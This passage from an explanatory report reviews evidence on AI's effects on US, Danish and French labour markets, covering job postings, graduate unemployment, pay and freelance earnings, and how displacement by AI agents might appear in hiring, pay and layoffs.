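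Dodini and Smith found a similar pattern in Texas in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a study for the Dallas Fed, part of the US central bank. They compared occupations within the same industry, using records of what people do with Claude. Job advertisements fell by about 5% more by the end of 2023, and about 8% more by early 2025, in occupations where the share of automatable tasks was 10 percentage points higher. They estimate that AI reduced all online job advertisements in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. Beginners probably lost most, because more than half of the typical firm's advertisements require no more than two years' experience.

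Other Federal Reserve researchers find much less of an effect. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, found little sign of a distinct fall in postings for occupations exposed to AI. Liu and Webber (2026), in the Federal Reserve Board note *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, found no drop in total advertisements at firms or industries that use more AI. Because this measure is a total, it would not show a firm replacing advertisements for clerks with advertisements for salespeople.

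That explanation isn't quite enough, because Dodini and Smith found that by early 2026, existing firms with more exposed jobs had also cut their total advertisements by 8% to 9%. However, Dodini and Smith grouped firms by the jobs they used to advertise, while Liu and Webber grouped them by whether they use AI, which growing firms may be more likely to do. Advertisements are also an imperfect guide to hiring, since AI makes them so easy to write that employers may advertise jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

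### Recent graduates

Unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. SIEPR calls this their hardest job market in years and concludes that AI may be partly responsible, because junior jobs often consist of the routine research, analysis and writing that models now do well.

The class of 2026 does not seem to have fared worse than earlier ones. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates look for work and when AI was in wider use than in any earlier summer. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Some graduates may have stopped looking, so Fairlie and Wu also counted those who said they wanted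 a job. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment was higher where people could do the work remotely.

These results and the payroll study could both be right. A graduate who can't get a job as a junior analyst and works in a shop instead is missing from the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's survey is also much smaller than the payroll records, so it could miss a modest effect. The survey is still good evidence that graduate employment didn't suddenly collapse when agents began to spread.

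### Pay and freelance work

AI has so far had little visible effect on employees' base pay. In the payroll data, pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, for both young and older workers. A fall in pay might not show up in the average, because a firm that hires fewer beginners is left with better-paid staff. To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated people who stayed with the same employer from new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages, but young people's starting pay had no obvious link with exposure.

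The records leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. Dodini and Smith report that state records suggest AI has affected the earnings of recent Texas graduates as well as their employment, though they do not say by how much. Nationally, hourly pay rose 3% in the year to November while prices rose 3.7%, but these figures cover workers in general and don't show that AI caused the fall in real pay.

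The effect on freelancers' pay is clearer. Since the release of new AI software in 2022, freelancers in more exposed occupations have had 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. This implies that earnings per contract fell by about 3% (0.95/0.98). *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) also cites a study that found large falls in freelance job postings for writing and coding.

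Experienced freelancers who charged high prices lost the most, the opposite of the pattern among employees. A likely reason is that clients often paid them extra for polished work, which a cheaper freelancer can now produce with an assistant. Ide and Talamàs' model predicts this for AI co-pilots. An experienced employee also knows the firm and handles its unusual cases, which protects part of the job. Freelance projects are usually separate, so the client can reconsider the price each time.

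### Denmark and France

Denmark's unusually complete records let researchers link workers' use of AI to their pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Most employers in exposed occupations had encouraged workers to use chatbots, and workers reported that the tools helped, but firms responded by rearranging tasks and adding new ones.

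This is strong evidence that assistants can be widely used without quickly changing pay or hours. It is weaker evidence about people the firms never hired, because they have no earnings there to compare.

The French results are closer to the American ones. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that since late 2022 firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others. Fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively is no different from elsewhere. France did not have the American tax change, so that can't explain the same pattern there. The pandemic and the rise in interest rates might, since both countries experienced them.

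### Why the data mostly record assistants

Most of the evidence ends before agents were in wide use, as the table shows.

| Evidence | Latest data | State of agents at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Danish pay and hours | Late 2024 | Mostly experimental |
| Zakerinia and colleagues' advertisements | March 2025 | Claude Code a month old; Codex agent not yet released |
| US payroll study | June 2026 | Codex used by under a fifth of ChatGPT users in organisations |
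| Fairlie and Wu's graduates | August 2026 | Routine for many developers, less common elsewhere |

The payroll study is recent enough to show the beginning of any effect from agents. By its main measure, the shortfall among young workers was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. Agents became much better and more popular between those dates, too late to have caused the first 15 points. The shortfall also grew no faster after July 2025, at about 0.4 points a month compared with about 0.5 before.

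This is weak evidence against a large early effect of agents. Firms need time to change their hiring plans after they buy a new tool, and many hire graduates only once a year. If a company decided in May 2026 not to hire someone for September, that decision would not affect the June figures. No payroll study yet covers the models released in autumn 2026.

The exposure scores researchers use to sort occupations could also become a problem, because they date from the time of GPT-4 and don't measure whether an agent can finish a task. They still rank occupations in almost the same order as the Agent Delegability Index, but two equally exposed occupations could fare very differently if agents can complete the work in only one of them.

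### How displacement by agents would show up

If agents begin to replace employees, hiring will probably fall first. Leaving a vacancy open costs an employer nothing, whereas dismissing staff means severance pay, lost knowledge and low morale. Suppose a department has 100 junior staff, 30% of them leave or are promoted each year, and it normally hires 30 replacements. If it hires only 24 a year, it will have 94 juniors after one year, 90 after two and 87 after three, a 13% drop without any dismissals.

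Pay would probably respond next. Firms seldom cut the wages of people they already employ, so weaker demand for workers would first show up in lower starting salaries and smaller raises. Layoffs would rise later, once firms trusted agents enough to cut jobs that people still held. Not every firm follows this order. Block, for example, went straight to mass layoffs.

By mid-2026, hiring of young people had clearly fallen in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and France. Lower pay was visible mainly among freelancers. Separations had not risen in the payroll data, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. The first stage of displacement would produce this pattern, but a long general hiring slowdown would produce much the same one.

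Any effect specific to agents should appear first in software, because developers delegate far more than other workers. According to SIEPR, employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing by July 2026, though more slowly, and advertisements for developers had risen faster than those for other jobs over the previous year. Software employers seem to be using some of the saved time to build more software. Displacement would be clearer if starting pay fell and separations rose among developers, including experienced ones, while other office workers with similar education kept their jobs.
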